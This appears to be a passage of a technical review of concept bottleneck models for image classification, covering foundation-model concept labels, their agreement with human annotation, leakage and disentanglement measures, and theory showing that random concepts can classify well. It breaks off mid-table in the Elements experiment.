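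There is good evidence that encoders share errors. Delisle and Perona ranked the 80 scenes by difficulty for each of their 22 encoders. Their overlap figures imply that about half of the 20 hardest scenes for one encoder are also among the 20 hardest for another, compared with a quarter if the rankings were unrelated. Encoders with the same training recipe agree only slightly more than those with different recipes. Checking CLIP's concept labels with SigLIP therefore catches fewer mistakes than it would if the two models' errors were unrelated.

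A model built on CLIP can inherit CLIP's errors. Delisle and Perona cite earlier research that used pairs of images that look clearly different to people but almost the same to CLIP. It found that multimodal models using CLIP's image encoder failed on these pairs too. LLaVA is one such model, so its rationales aren't an independent check on CLIP. SAM 3 isn't fully independent of CLIP-type encoders either, because it uses Perception Encoder as its backbone.

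Models trained without text can make similar mistakes. In the examples shown in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026), CLIP often picks an image with the wrong arrangement of parts, and so do DINOv2 and MAE, which learned from images alone. Barlow Twins and VICReg, which also learned without text, find the right image. The examples are only illustrative, but they suggest that these errors are common but not inevitable.

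None of these comparisons built an explanation and checked whether it hid a shared cue, so that last step is an untested argument. The closest result comes from CLIP-Dissect, which correctly named an output neuron "heron" from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. CLIP and the classifier may both have been responding to water, but a reader could not tell that from the name.

Researchers could measure the effect by planting biases in two classifiers, training one to rely on a cue that CLIP already associates with the class, such as water behind herons, and the other on a cue that CLIP doesn't, such as a small grey square in the corner. If an explanation method found the square much more often than the water, the likely reason would be that CLIP and the classifier both associate water with herons, provided that the method could name both cues and the two classifiers relied on them equally.

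## Concept labels from foundation models compared with human annotation

A concept bottleneck model predicts the class from concept scores alone, so errors in a foundation model's concept labels carry over into the classifier. Some datasets have human labels for every concept, which lets researchers measure how often the foundation model is wrong and how its errors affect the finished classifier.

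### The two parts of a concept bottleneck model

Koh and co-workers introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. Its concept extractor $f$ turns an image $x$ into scores $\hat c$ for $k$ named concepts, and a final layer $g$, usually linear, predicts the class from those scores:

$$\hat c=f(x),\qquad g(\hat c)=W\hat c+b$$

Concept $j$ adds $W_{yj}\hat c_j$ to the score of class $y$. If "yellow belly" has a score of 2 and a weight of 1.5 for "goldfinch", it adds 3 to the goldfinch score. A user who sees that the belly is grey can correct the concept's score and watch how the prediction changes.

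Training uses one loss for the concepts and one for the classes, both averaged over the training images:

$$L_C=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p(c_j\mid x),\qquad L_Y=-\log p(y\mid x)$$

Sequential training first trains the extractor with $L_C$, then trains the final layer on the extractor's output with $L_Y$. Joint training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, so the class loss can push class information into the concept scores. Training with $L_Y$ alone does not constrain the "yellow belly" score to represent yellow bellies.

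The concept loss needs a label for every concept in every training image. The bird dataset CUB has 112 concepts, so a training set of 4,800 photographs needs more than half a million labels.

### LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM

Three well-known methods get their surrogate labels from a helper model.

LaBo (Language in a Bottle, 2023) scores each concept by the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the concept phrase. It trains only the final layer and has no extractor of its own, so CLIP has to run for every new image.

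Label-free CBM (2023) trains an extractor to reproduce CLIP's similarities on the training images. After training, it no longer needs CLIP's text encoder, and the extractor can be built on a different vision model. A penalty on the final layer's weights sets most of them to zero, so each class depends on only a few concepts.

VLG-CBM (2024) labels images with the object detector Grounding DINO. If the detector finds a box for a concept such as "yellow belly" with enough confidence, the image gets the label "present" for that concept. The extractor learns these yes-or-no labels with the loss $L_C$. The method can also train on the contents of the boxes alone, so that the concept depends less on the background.

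Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and LaBo can all take their concept set from a language model, which lists features that would help to identify each class. The lists are long. For CUB, Label-free CBM used 370 concepts, VLG-CBM 723 and LaBo at least 2,000. Some concepts can't be seen in a photograph, such as "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "loud, rasping voice". CLIP still returns a similarity for these, and the final layer may use it. VLG-CBM's list included "a loud caw" even after filtering with an object detector, which should remove concepts that can't be located in an image.

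### How often the labels agree with human ones

The papers that introduced these methods mainly reported how well the models predicted classes. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, examined the concepts instead. The main results first appeared in a 2025 preprint by Debole, Passerini and colleagues with the same title. They used three datasets:

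- Shapes3d contains computer-generated scenes with one object. Its 42 concepts are the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size and shape. The task is to say whether the object is a red pill.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, with 39 concepts such as "bangs" and "wearing lipstick". The task is to predict the person's gender.
- CUB has 200 bird species and 112 concepts such as "yellow belly".

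Every method received the human concept list, so bad phrases from a language model could not affect the comparison. Debole and colleagues added a simple baseline, a small version of LLaVA that answers yes or no for each concept in each training image. This table compares the helpers' labels with the human ones. Precision is the share of reported concepts that are correct, and recall is the share of true concepts that the helper reports.

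| Helper model | Shapes3d, precision / recall | CelebA, precision / recall | CUB, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The CLIP row overstates how well CLIP would do without human labels. CLIP's similarities need a threshold, and Debole and colleagues fitted one for each concept using human labels from part of the test set. The fitted slope could even be negative, so that a low similarity counted as "present".

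The results on Shapes3d are surprisingly bad for such simple pictures. Five of the 42 concepts are true of each image, so random labels would have a precision of about 0.12, and LLaVA did no better than that. Debole and colleagues suspect that synthetic images are too unlike the helpers' training data, since the models can surely recognise colours and shapes. Another likely cause is that 30 of the 42 concepts assign a colour to one of three surfaces, as in "red wall" and "red object". As the tests of exchanged colours showed, CLIP-type encoders often fail to match colours to the right objects. Grounding DINO's high recall and low precision would also make sense if it detected "red floor" whenever an image contained a floor or something red. Some of the size concepts, such as "slightly big object", are also hard to judge without seeing the other images.

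On CelebA, a foundation model's label can differ from the human label without being wrong, because two people would often disagree about concepts such as "attractive", "big nose" and "pointy nose".

Grounding DINO's result on CUB is the only one that comes close to replacing human annotators, but its precision may depend on how the researchers queried the detector. If they asked only about concepts that apply to the bird's true species, it could hardly report a wrong one, and its precision would be high even if it recognised the bird's parts poorly. The preprint includes the prompt for LLaVA but doesn't list the phrases given to Grounding DINO for each CUB image. LLaVA's prompt began by naming the true class, so LLaVA could answer from learned associations with the species without using the image.

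Comparison with CUB's labels may not reveal this problem. The widely used 112-concept version gives every photograph of a species the same labels, even if the bird has its back to the camera. A model that ignored the photograph and listed the species' typical features would therefore agree very well with them. Whether the 0.97 figure reflects what is visible in the images could be tested by asking the detector about all 112 concepts for every image, without naming the species, and checking its answers against labels for individual photographs.

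### Why a concept AUC of 0.31 isn't worse than chance

Debole and colleagues evaluated the finished models' concept scores with an AUC, which they define as the area under the ROC curve. Guessing should give 0.5, as with CoSy's AUC. But LaBo and Label-free CBM both have an AUC of 0.31 on Shapes3d, and most other values for models with surrogate labels are also below 0.5.

The explanation is probably that the numbers are a different measure. In a follow-up, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, report ROC areas for the same methods on the same datasets. The label scores and disentanglement of LaBo and Label-free CBM on Shapes3d are identical in the two papers, but the AUCs are not:

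| Dataset and model | AUC in the original study | ROC area in *Concepts Worth Having* | Share of concept labels that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d, LaBo | 0.31 | 0.72 | 14% |
| Shapes3d, Label-free CBM | 0.31 | 0.72 | 14% |
| CelebA, Label-free CBM | 0.41 | 0.68 | 22% |
| CUB, LaBo | 0.25 | 0.66 | 20% |
| CUB, Label-free CBM | 0.25 | 0.45 | 20% |
| CUB, VLG-CBM | 0.79 | 0.91 | 20% |

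The area under the precision-recall curve fits the original numbers better than the ROC area rescaled so that chance is 0. Random guessing gives a precision-recall area equal to the share of positive labels, and every value in the original study is above this share. Rescaling the ROC area doesn't produce the original numbers, since 0.72 would become 0.44. Neither paper explains the difference.

If this is right, the concept scores on Shapes3d are better than chance but still poor. Label-free CBM's concept scores on CUB are close to chance, with the area under the precision-recall curve slightly above it and the area under the ROC curve slightly below.

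### How to measure leakage

An accurate concept score can also contain information about something other than the concept it is named after. In an example from Debole and colleagues, a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the score for "young" because the team's name helps it predict "male". Someone reading the explanation would then think that the person's youth influenced the prediction.

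Their measure of leakage compares the model's scores with human labels as a basis for predicting the class:

1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their human labels correlate with the class, weakest first.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the class from the human labels of the first $\ell$ concepts, and another from the model's scores for the same concepts.
3. Subtract the F1-score of the human-label classifier from that of the model-score classifier to get $\text{gap}_\ell$. Repeat this for every $\ell$ from 1 to $k$.

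With $F_\ell$ for the F1-score of the human-label classifier, the result is

$$\text{LEAK}=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\text{gap}_\ell,0)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}(1-F_\ell)}$$

Suppose the human labels give F1-scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 for three concepts, and the model's scores give 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85. The gaps are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.05, and the negative one counts as zero, so the numerator is 0.4. The denominator is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1, so the leakage is 0.4.

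This measure counts some harmless information as leakage. A human label records only whether the belly is yellow, but a model's score can also reflect *how* yellow it is, which may legitimately help to identify the species. The measure can also miss leakage. Debole and colleagues warn that a model that predicts classes badly will have small or negative gaps whatever its scores contain.

Two further measures concern the concepts' relations to each other. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicts each human-labelled concept from all the model's scores. $R_{ij}$ is the importance of the model's score $i$ for the human concept $j$, and $P_{ij}$ is the same number divided by the total for score $i$. The disentanglement of score $i$ is

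$$D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{k}P_{ij}\log_k P_{ij}$$

This is 1 if the score is informative about a single concept and 0 if it is equally informative about all of them. But some concepts really do occur together, such as lipstick and make-up. The impurity score therefore repeats the procedure with the human labels in place of the model's scores, which gives a matrix $R^{*}$, and measures the difference:

$$\text{OIS}=\frac{2}{k}\sum_{i,j}\big(R_{ij}-R^{*}_{ij}\big)^2$$

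### Good predictions from poor concepts

The table gives averages over five runs. "Human labels" is an ordinary concept bottleneck model, and the AUC values are from the original study.

| Dataset and model | Class F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage (lower is better) | Disentanglement | Impurity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shapes3d**, human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
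| LLaVA labels | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| **CelebA**, human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA labels | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
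| VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| **CUB**, human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| LLaVA labels | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Label-free CBM recognises red pills almost perfectly on Shapes3d, although its scores for "red object" and "pill shaped object" can't be very reliable if the average concept score is so poor. The reason lies in how the model combines them. In this experiment, the extractor was a linear layer $W_c$ on top of CLIP's image features $z$, which didn't change during training. The final layer is also linear, so the class scores are

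$$W(W_c z)+b=(WW_c)z+b$$

This is a single linear classifier on CLIP's features. The 42 scores can carry up to 42 independent pieces of information about the image, and the final layer can recombine them regardless of the concepts' names. A longer concept set carries more information, and even meaningless concepts can then support accurate predictions. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes a "linearity problem" that makes recent models bypass the bottleneck entirely. This is presumably the same effect.

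An explanation that lists these scores will mislead a reader who takes "red object" to mean that the object is red, even though the scores produce the prediction.

On CelebA, all three established methods with surrogate labels predicted gender better than the model trained on human labels, even though their concepts were much less accurate. High class accuracy therefore doesn't show that the concepts are right. Human labels don't prevent leakage either, since the model trained on them has a leakage score of 0.41, mostly due to a few concepts such as "big lips" and "bald".

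The LLaVA baseline's leakage of 0.99 may come from its prompt. If the prompt states that the picture shows a man, LLaVA may answer "no" to "wearing lipstick" without using the image, so the label becomes partly a label for gender. "Goatee" and "wearing lipstick" were among the most entangled concepts in this model. The leakage value is odd, though, because under the formula it requires nearly perfect gender predictions from almost every subset of concepts, while the model's own final layer reached an F1-score of only 0.95. Repeating the annotation without the class name would show how much the prompt contributes.

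The measure can miss leakage when class predictions are poor, so the low leakage on CUB isn't reassuring. LaBo, for example, has the lowest class score there and a leakage of 0.01. VLG-CBM and the LLaVA baseline have low leakage on Shapes3d for the same reason. Only about one image in 40 shows a red pill, so a model that always predicted "no" would get an F1-score of 0.49 averaged over both classes, and these two models scored only slightly higher.

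Debole and colleagues write in their abstract that concept accuracy and quality "are not strongly correlated". This holds for leakage, but across their 75 trained models, concept AUC had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with impurity. More accurate labels would therefore probably increase disentanglement and reduce impurity. The tiny p-values they report overstate the evidence, because the 75 models are five runs each of only 15 combinations of method and dataset.

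### Better helper models

Larger multimodal models may produce better labels, but Debole and colleagues did not test them because of the cost. Asking about each concept in each image separately would take about 540,000 questions for CUB's training set and 2 million for the Shapes3d images. A model could answer all the questions about an image at once, though perhaps less accurately.

The annotation results are little help in predicting which foundation model will label a new dataset well. LLaVA was the best of the three on CelebA but the worst on Shapes3d, and Grounding DINO was excellent on CUB but mediocre on faces. Newer models also have weaknesses that matter for labelling, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash's sensitivity to the order of the options. Anyone using one of these models on a new dataset should therefore label a few hundred of its images by hand and measure how well the model's labels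 agree with theirs.

### Correcting the labels with a few human ones

Once someone has labelled a few hundred images, those labels can also improve the model. *Concepts Worth Having* proposes VH-CBM, which uses the helper only to judge which images are alike:

1. A vision model, either CLIP or DINOv3, turns every image into an embedding.
2. People label the concepts in a small number of images.
3. For each concept, a Gaussian process predicts the label of every other image from the labelled ones.
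4. A linear layer learns to predict the class from these predictions, using all the training images.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives more weight to nearby examples and reports how uncertain it is. Here the similarity of two images with embeddings $z_a$ and $z_b$ is

$$K(z_a,z_b)=\alpha^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_a-z_b\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\rho$ are learned. If the nearest labelled photographs all show yellow bellies, the new one probably does too. If no labelled photograph is close, the uncertainty is high, and the method can ask a person to label that concept.

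In the experiments, labelling began with 40 images and continued in five rounds, up to the equivalent of 340 fully labelled images. The table shows the F1-score of the concept predictions. Derma is a collection of skin lesion images, and its seven concepts are types of lesion.

| Dataset | Best of LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM | Ordinary bottleneck model, 340 images | VH-CBM with CLIP, 340 images | VH-CBM with DINOv3, 340 images | Ordinary bottleneck model, all human labels |
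|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Derma | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The gains were large where the helper's labels were bad. On Derma, the three methods without human labels had ROC areas between 0.50 and 0.57, so their concepts were close to guesses. A doctor who read "melanoma" in such a model's explanation would learn almost nothing about the lesion. On CUB, where VLG-CBM already did well, VH-CBM gained only 3 points with CLIP and 10 with DINOv3.

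VH-CBM replaces CLIP's labels rather than correcting them. It never uses CLIP's text encoder, and DINOv3 has no text encoder. The method now assumes only that images with similar embeddings tend to share concepts, not that the helper links the phrase "yellow belly" to the right images. This assumption can also fail. If most of the labelled yellow-bellied birds sit on thistles, the Gaussian process may label a grey bird on a thistle "yellow belly".

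Human labels probably account for more of the gain than the Gaussian process. A linear classifier on DINOv3's embeddings, trained on the same number of images, did about as well as VH-CBM or better on CelebA and Derma. Choosing the most uncertain concepts for labelling also made little difference. Choosing images at random instead changed the F1-scores by at most 4 points, and sometimes raised them.

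For CUB, "a few labels" can mean about 38,000, because 340 images are each labeled for 112 concepts. This is still only 7% of what full annotation requires.

VH-CBM's uncertainty estimates may be as useful as its accuracy. Its predicted probabilities closely matched the actual frequencies, with a calibration error of 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.31 or more for the ordinary models with human labels. An explanation could therefore mark the concepts with uncertain predictions.

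However, *Concepts Worth Having* doesn't report leakage, and some results suggest that it remains. On CelebA, VH-CBM with CLIP predicted gender slightly better than the model with all human labels (0.98 against 0.96), even though its concepts were less accurate and its disentanglement was lower (0.40 against 0.75). The final layer may therefore be using information beyond the named concepts, as it did in the models without human labels.

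### Scoring concepts on SAM segments

*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) describes SEG-MIL-CBM, which scores concepts separately for each part of the image so that an explanation can show where a concept is. To find these parts, the method uses CLIP to select the phrases that best match the image, Grounding DINO to draw boxes for them, and SAM to turn the boxes into segments. It then discards very small and very large segments and merges those that mostly overlap.

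A network then computes concept scores $z_{i,k}$ for each segment $i$. Training rewards it for agreeing with CLIP's scores for the same segment. It also learns an attention weight $\alpha_{i,y}$, which says how much segment $i$ counts towards class $y$. Leaving out a constant and an optional correction for segment size, the class score is

$$\ell_y=\sum_i\alpha_{i,y}\sum_k w_{y,k}\,z_{i,k}$$

Each term in the class score belongs to one concept in one segment. Suppose the bird segment has an attention weight of 0.7 and the thistle segment 0.3, and the weights for "goldfinch" are 2 for "yellow belly" and 1 for "thistle". If the bird segment scores 1.5 on "yellow belly", it adds 0.7 × 2 × 1.5 = 2.1 to the class score. If the thistle segment scores 2 on "thistle", it adds 0.3 × 1 × 2 = 0.6. The explanation lists these same numbers, so no separate method has to estimate them afterwards.

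Separating the bird from its background should help when the background is misleading. Eisenberg and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, where most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water, and on Pawrious, their own dataset of generated dog images. In the Pawrious training images, 90% of companion dogs stand in snow and 90% of working dogs stand in jungle. Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any combination of animal and background.

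| Method | Waterbirds, average / worst group | Pawrious, average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 97.3% / 60.0% | 98.6% / 75.6% |
| Label-free CBM | 81.8% / 54.6% | 94.7% / 46.7% |
| SALF-CBM, which scores concepts at each location | 78.9% / 65.1% | – |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | 85.7% / 72.0% | 97.7% / 87.4% |
| GroupDRO, trained with group labels, no explanation | 96.0% / 86.0% | 90.8% / 86.7% |

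SEG-MIL-CBM clearly improves on the other bottleneck models, although the comparison with SALF-CBM uses Eisenberg and colleagues' own implementation because SALF-CBM's full training code wasn't available. On Waterbirds, SEG-MIL-CBM's average accuracy is still more than 11 points lower than an ordinary classifier's.

The improvement seems to come from dividing the image into segments and weighting them, rather than from the concept labels. When Eisenberg and colleagues removed the training term that ties the scores to CLIP's, which left the concept names meaningless, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.0%, compared with 71.3% for the full method in the same experiment. Accuracy fell to 68.7% when they used the whole image as a single segment, and to 66.5% when they gave all segments equal attention.

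A deletion test on CUB gives a similar result. To avoid grey patches, the test sets a segment's features to zero instead of painting over its pixels. Removing the five highest-ranked segments changed 22.2% of predictions, compared with 17.6% when segments were ranked by CLIP's scores and 6.9% when they were ranked at random. But ranking the segments by attention alone, without any concepts, gave almost the same curves, so the test supports the choice of segments but provides little evidence about the words attached to them.

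To check the concept names, Eisenberg and colleagues matched them to CUB's human-annotated attributes and measured how highly each explanation ranked the attributes the bird had. The average precision was 18.4 out of 100, compared with 11.2 for a random order and 17.1 for ranking the concept names by attention alone. The explanations may well highlight the right part of the bird, but the concept names given for that part agree with human annotation only a little better than chance.

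## Theory and synthetic tests of concept labels

A concept bottleneck model can recognise red pills almost perfectly from poor scores for "red object" and "pill shaped object", because its final layer can recombine the scores. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) uses linear algebra to work out how meaningless the concepts can be before the predictions get worse, then reports tests on synthetic images for which every concept is known exactly. The models it studies keep an existing network's features $f(x)$ fixed and train only a concept layer $\pi$ and a new final layer.

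### What "faithful" means for a concept layer

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if it minimises the average error of its concept scores on the images of the task. With $c$ for the true concept labels and $\mathcal L$ for the loss, its parameters $\theta$ must achieve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,c)\sim P_{\text{task}}}\big[\mathcal L(\pi_\theta(f(x)),\,c)\big]$$

The score for "yellow belly" should therefore match, as closely as possible, whether the bird has a yellow belly. This property, which we can call "concept faithfulness", is narrower than faithfulness in the usual sense, which requires an explanation to match the target model. Suppose a classifier recognises goldfinches by thistles, and someone builds a concept layer on its features that detects yellow bellies perfectly. The layer has concept faithfulness, but its scores don't explain the original classifier's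 predictions.

The definition only requires the best layer available. If the network's features contain no information about belly colour, the best layer can do little more than give every bird the same score, but it still counts as faithful. A faithful layer can also leak information. In one of the synthetic tests, a layer that made no concept errors still passed extra class information to the final layer.

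### Why meaningless concepts can classify well

Suppose a network has $d$ features, but the features of all real images lie in a subspace with only $m$ dimensions. Then the features $a$ of any image can be written as $a=Uz$, where the columns of $U$ are a basis for the subspace and $z$ is a list of $m$ numbers. Now replace the concepts with $K$ random directions, the rows of a matrix $P$. The concept scores are

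$$c=Pa=(PU)z$$

If $K\ge m$, the columns of $PU$ are linearly independent with probability 1, so the pseudoinverse recovers $z$ from the scores, and with it the original features:

$$a=U(PU)^{+}c$$

If the original final layer computes the class scores as $W_g a$, a new final layer with weights $W_gU(PU)^{+}$ produces exactly the same scores from the random concepts.

The earlier classifier with two features shows how misleading this can be. Its features were $z_1$ for thistles and $z_2$ for yellow, and its score for "goldfinch" was $2z_1$. Let the score for "red crest" be $z_1+z_2$ and the score for "webbed feet" be $z_1-z_2$, although neither score has anything to do with crests or feet. A final layer that adds the two gets $2z_1$, so its predictions match the original ones exactly. For a photograph with the features (3, 4), "red crest" contributes 7 and "webbed feet" contributes −1. The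 explanation would be that the model recognised the goldfinch by its red crest, when its score depends only on thistles.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, had already proved a related result that doesn't need the features to lie in a small subspace. Let $w$ be the weights of any linear classifier on the features, and $\lambda_{\max}$ the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. With $k$ random concepts, the best final layer approximates that classifier with an expected squared error of at most

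$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{for }k<d,$$

and with no error for $k\ge d$. The factor in brackets appears because $k$ random directions capture, on average, a share $k/d$ of the squared length of any vector. This bound is pessimistic for networks whose features lie close to a small subspace, since about $m$ random concepts are then enough.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also consider features that lie on a curved surface of dimension $m$. The number of random concepts needed to preserve the distances between images then grows linearly with $m$ but only logarithmically with $d$. A flexible final layer could recover the features from these distances, but the linear final layer in most concept bottleneck models might not be able to, so this result doesn't establish how those models behave in practice.

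They therefore tried it on CIFAR-100, using features from one of CLIP's image encoders. They drew the concept layer at random, froze it, and trained only a linear final layer. As they added random concepts, the accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck, and a linear decoder could reconstruct the original features more closely. Models with real concepts, taken from Broden, from a database of common-sense knowledge or from a language model, were only slightly more accurate than models with random layers of the same size. The results on CIFAR-10, CUB and the synthetic images were similar. A concept bottleneck model's accuracy is therefore no evidence for its concepts unless the model is clearly more accurate than one with a random layer of the same size.

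### Limiting the number of concepts per class

Random concepts do well only when the final layer can combine many of them, so Srivastava and colleagues propose limiting how many it may use. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is the average number of non-zero weights per class. For $C$ classes, $k$ concepts and final-layer weights $W$,

$$\text{NEC}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf 1[W_{ij}\neq 0]$$

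They train the final layer with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, then remove the smallest remaining weights until only the chosen number are left. The table shows class accuracy with an average of five concepts per class. LaBo works only with CLIP's features.

| Dataset and features | Random concepts | LaBo | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 78.7% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
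| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 44.8% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 24.3% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 42.0% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | – | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | – | 53.5% | 75.8% |

With CLIP's features, the limit works as intended, and random concepts fall far behind VLG-CBM. In the last row, however, random concepts beat Label-free CBM by 15 points and come within 7 points of VLG-CBM, probably because this ResNet-18 was trained on CUB itself. Its features already separate the 200 species, so a few random mixtures of those features are enough to recognise most birds. The limit is therefore weakest for a network already trained on the task, as is usual when explaining an existing classifier.

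Even with a limit of five concepts per class, the final layer can choose the most useful five of 512 random scores for each species. A prediction also compares all 200 species, so it can depend on hundreds of scores. The limit has to stay low to hold down the accuracy of random concepts. On CIFAR-100, their accuracy rose from 29.5% with five concepts per class to 47.2% when Srivastava and colleagues averaged over six limits from 5 to 30, while VLG-CBM's accuracy barely changed.

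The limit also helps with faithfulness in the usual sense. Explanations often list only the top five concepts even when the model uses many more. On CUB, Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class in models trained without a limit. This changed 49% of Label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's, so a list of five concepts would leave out much of what determines these models' predictions. Only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, but a small change was almost guaranteed because the model had only about five weights per class to begin with.

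A short list can still contain the wrong concepts. With the limit applied, one of the concepts LaBo used to recognise a yellow bird was a series of "high, thin 'peeps'", which a photograph can't show. Limiting the weights also can't correct a "yellow belly" score that responds to thistles. What the score responds to depends on the labels used to train the concept layer.

### When label errors cancel out

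Schmalwasser and colleagues derived a condition under which wrong labels do no harm. For a linear concept layer with one of the usual losses, the gradient for one image is proportional to the prediction minus the label, multiplied by the image's features. Let $\hat c$ be the predicted concept score, $\tilde c$ the surrogate label and $c^*$ the true one. Training on the surrogate labels ends when the average gradient is zero:

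$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat c-\tilde c)\,f(x)\big]=0$$

At that point, the gradient of the true loss is proportional to

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat c-c^*)f(x)\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(\hat c-\tilde c)f(x)\big]}_{0}+\mathbb E\big[(\tilde c-c^*)f(x)\big]$$

Only the average product of the label error and each feature remains. If this average is zero for every feature, training on the true labels would have produced an equally good layer. Otherwise, the surrogate labels have moved the concept layer away from the best solution.

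Suppose we describe four photographs of birds with two features. The first, $y$, is +1 if the bird's belly is mostly yellow and −1 if it is mostly grey. The second, $t$, is +1 if the photograph contains a thistle and −1 otherwise. The true score for "yellow belly" is 0.7 for the yellow birds and 0.3 for the grey ones. Two helper models label the photographs, and each is off by 0.3 on every photograph.

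| Photograph | $y$ | $t$ | True score | Helper A | Error of A | Helper B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, thistle | +1 | +1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | +0.3 | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| Yellow, no thistle | +1 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Grey, thistle | −1 | +1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Grey, no thistle | −1 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

Helper A's errors sum to zero, both on their own and when multiplied by either feature. For the thistle feature, the average product is (0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3)/4 = 0. The best linear fit to A's labels is $0.5+0.2y$, which equals the true score for all four birds.

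Helper B's errors are positive whenever there is a thistle and negative whenever there isn't, so their average product with $t$ is 0.3. The best fit is $0.5+0.2y+0.3t$, which reproduces all of B's mistakes. It gives the grey bird on a thistle 0.6 for "yellow belly" and the yellow bird without a thistle only 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.5, both helpers mislabel two of the four photographs, but only B's errors damage the concept layer. Measuring label accuracy, as Debole and colleagues did, can't distinguish the two cases.

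Random mistakes in yes-or-no labels don't cancel exactly. A photograph showing a yellow belly can only be wrongly labelled "absent", and one without can only be wrongly labelled "present", so the errors are related to any feature that detects yellow bellies. Strictly speaking, random flips therefore violate the condition. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the average label is 0.75 for photographs with yellow bellies and 0.25 for the others. A layer trained on many such labels will learn scores near 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0, so it is less confident but still gives the right answer at a cut-off of 0.5.

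Helper models rarely make mistakes at random. VLG-CBM's labelling procedure builds in a systematic error, because it uses Grounding DINO to check only the concepts listed for the image's true class. If a language model leaves "black wings" off the goldfinch list but includes it for another species, every goldfinch in the training data gets the label "no black wings". Features that distinguish goldfinches from other species will predict this error very well.

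### The Elements experiment

To test the theory, Schmalwasser and colleagues needed images with known concepts and a known rule for assigning classes based on those concepts. They used Elements, a generator of simple images that Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Explaining Explainability* to study concept-based explanations. Elements draws shapes on a plain background and lets researchers set properties such as colour, texture and position.

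Schmalwasser and colleagues first trained a small network to identify the objects in pictures containing several objects. They then froze its features and built concept bottleneck models for pictures of a single object, with 36 classes such as "red striped square". For each model, they compared a final layer trained on the concept scores in the usual way with one that applied the rule that defines the classes. The second layer could identify a red striped square only if the scores for "red", "striped" and "square" were all right. Random guessing would be correct 3% of the time.

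| Training data for the concept layer | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, trained final layer | Class accuracy, true rule | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Pictures in which every object has the concept, true labels | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
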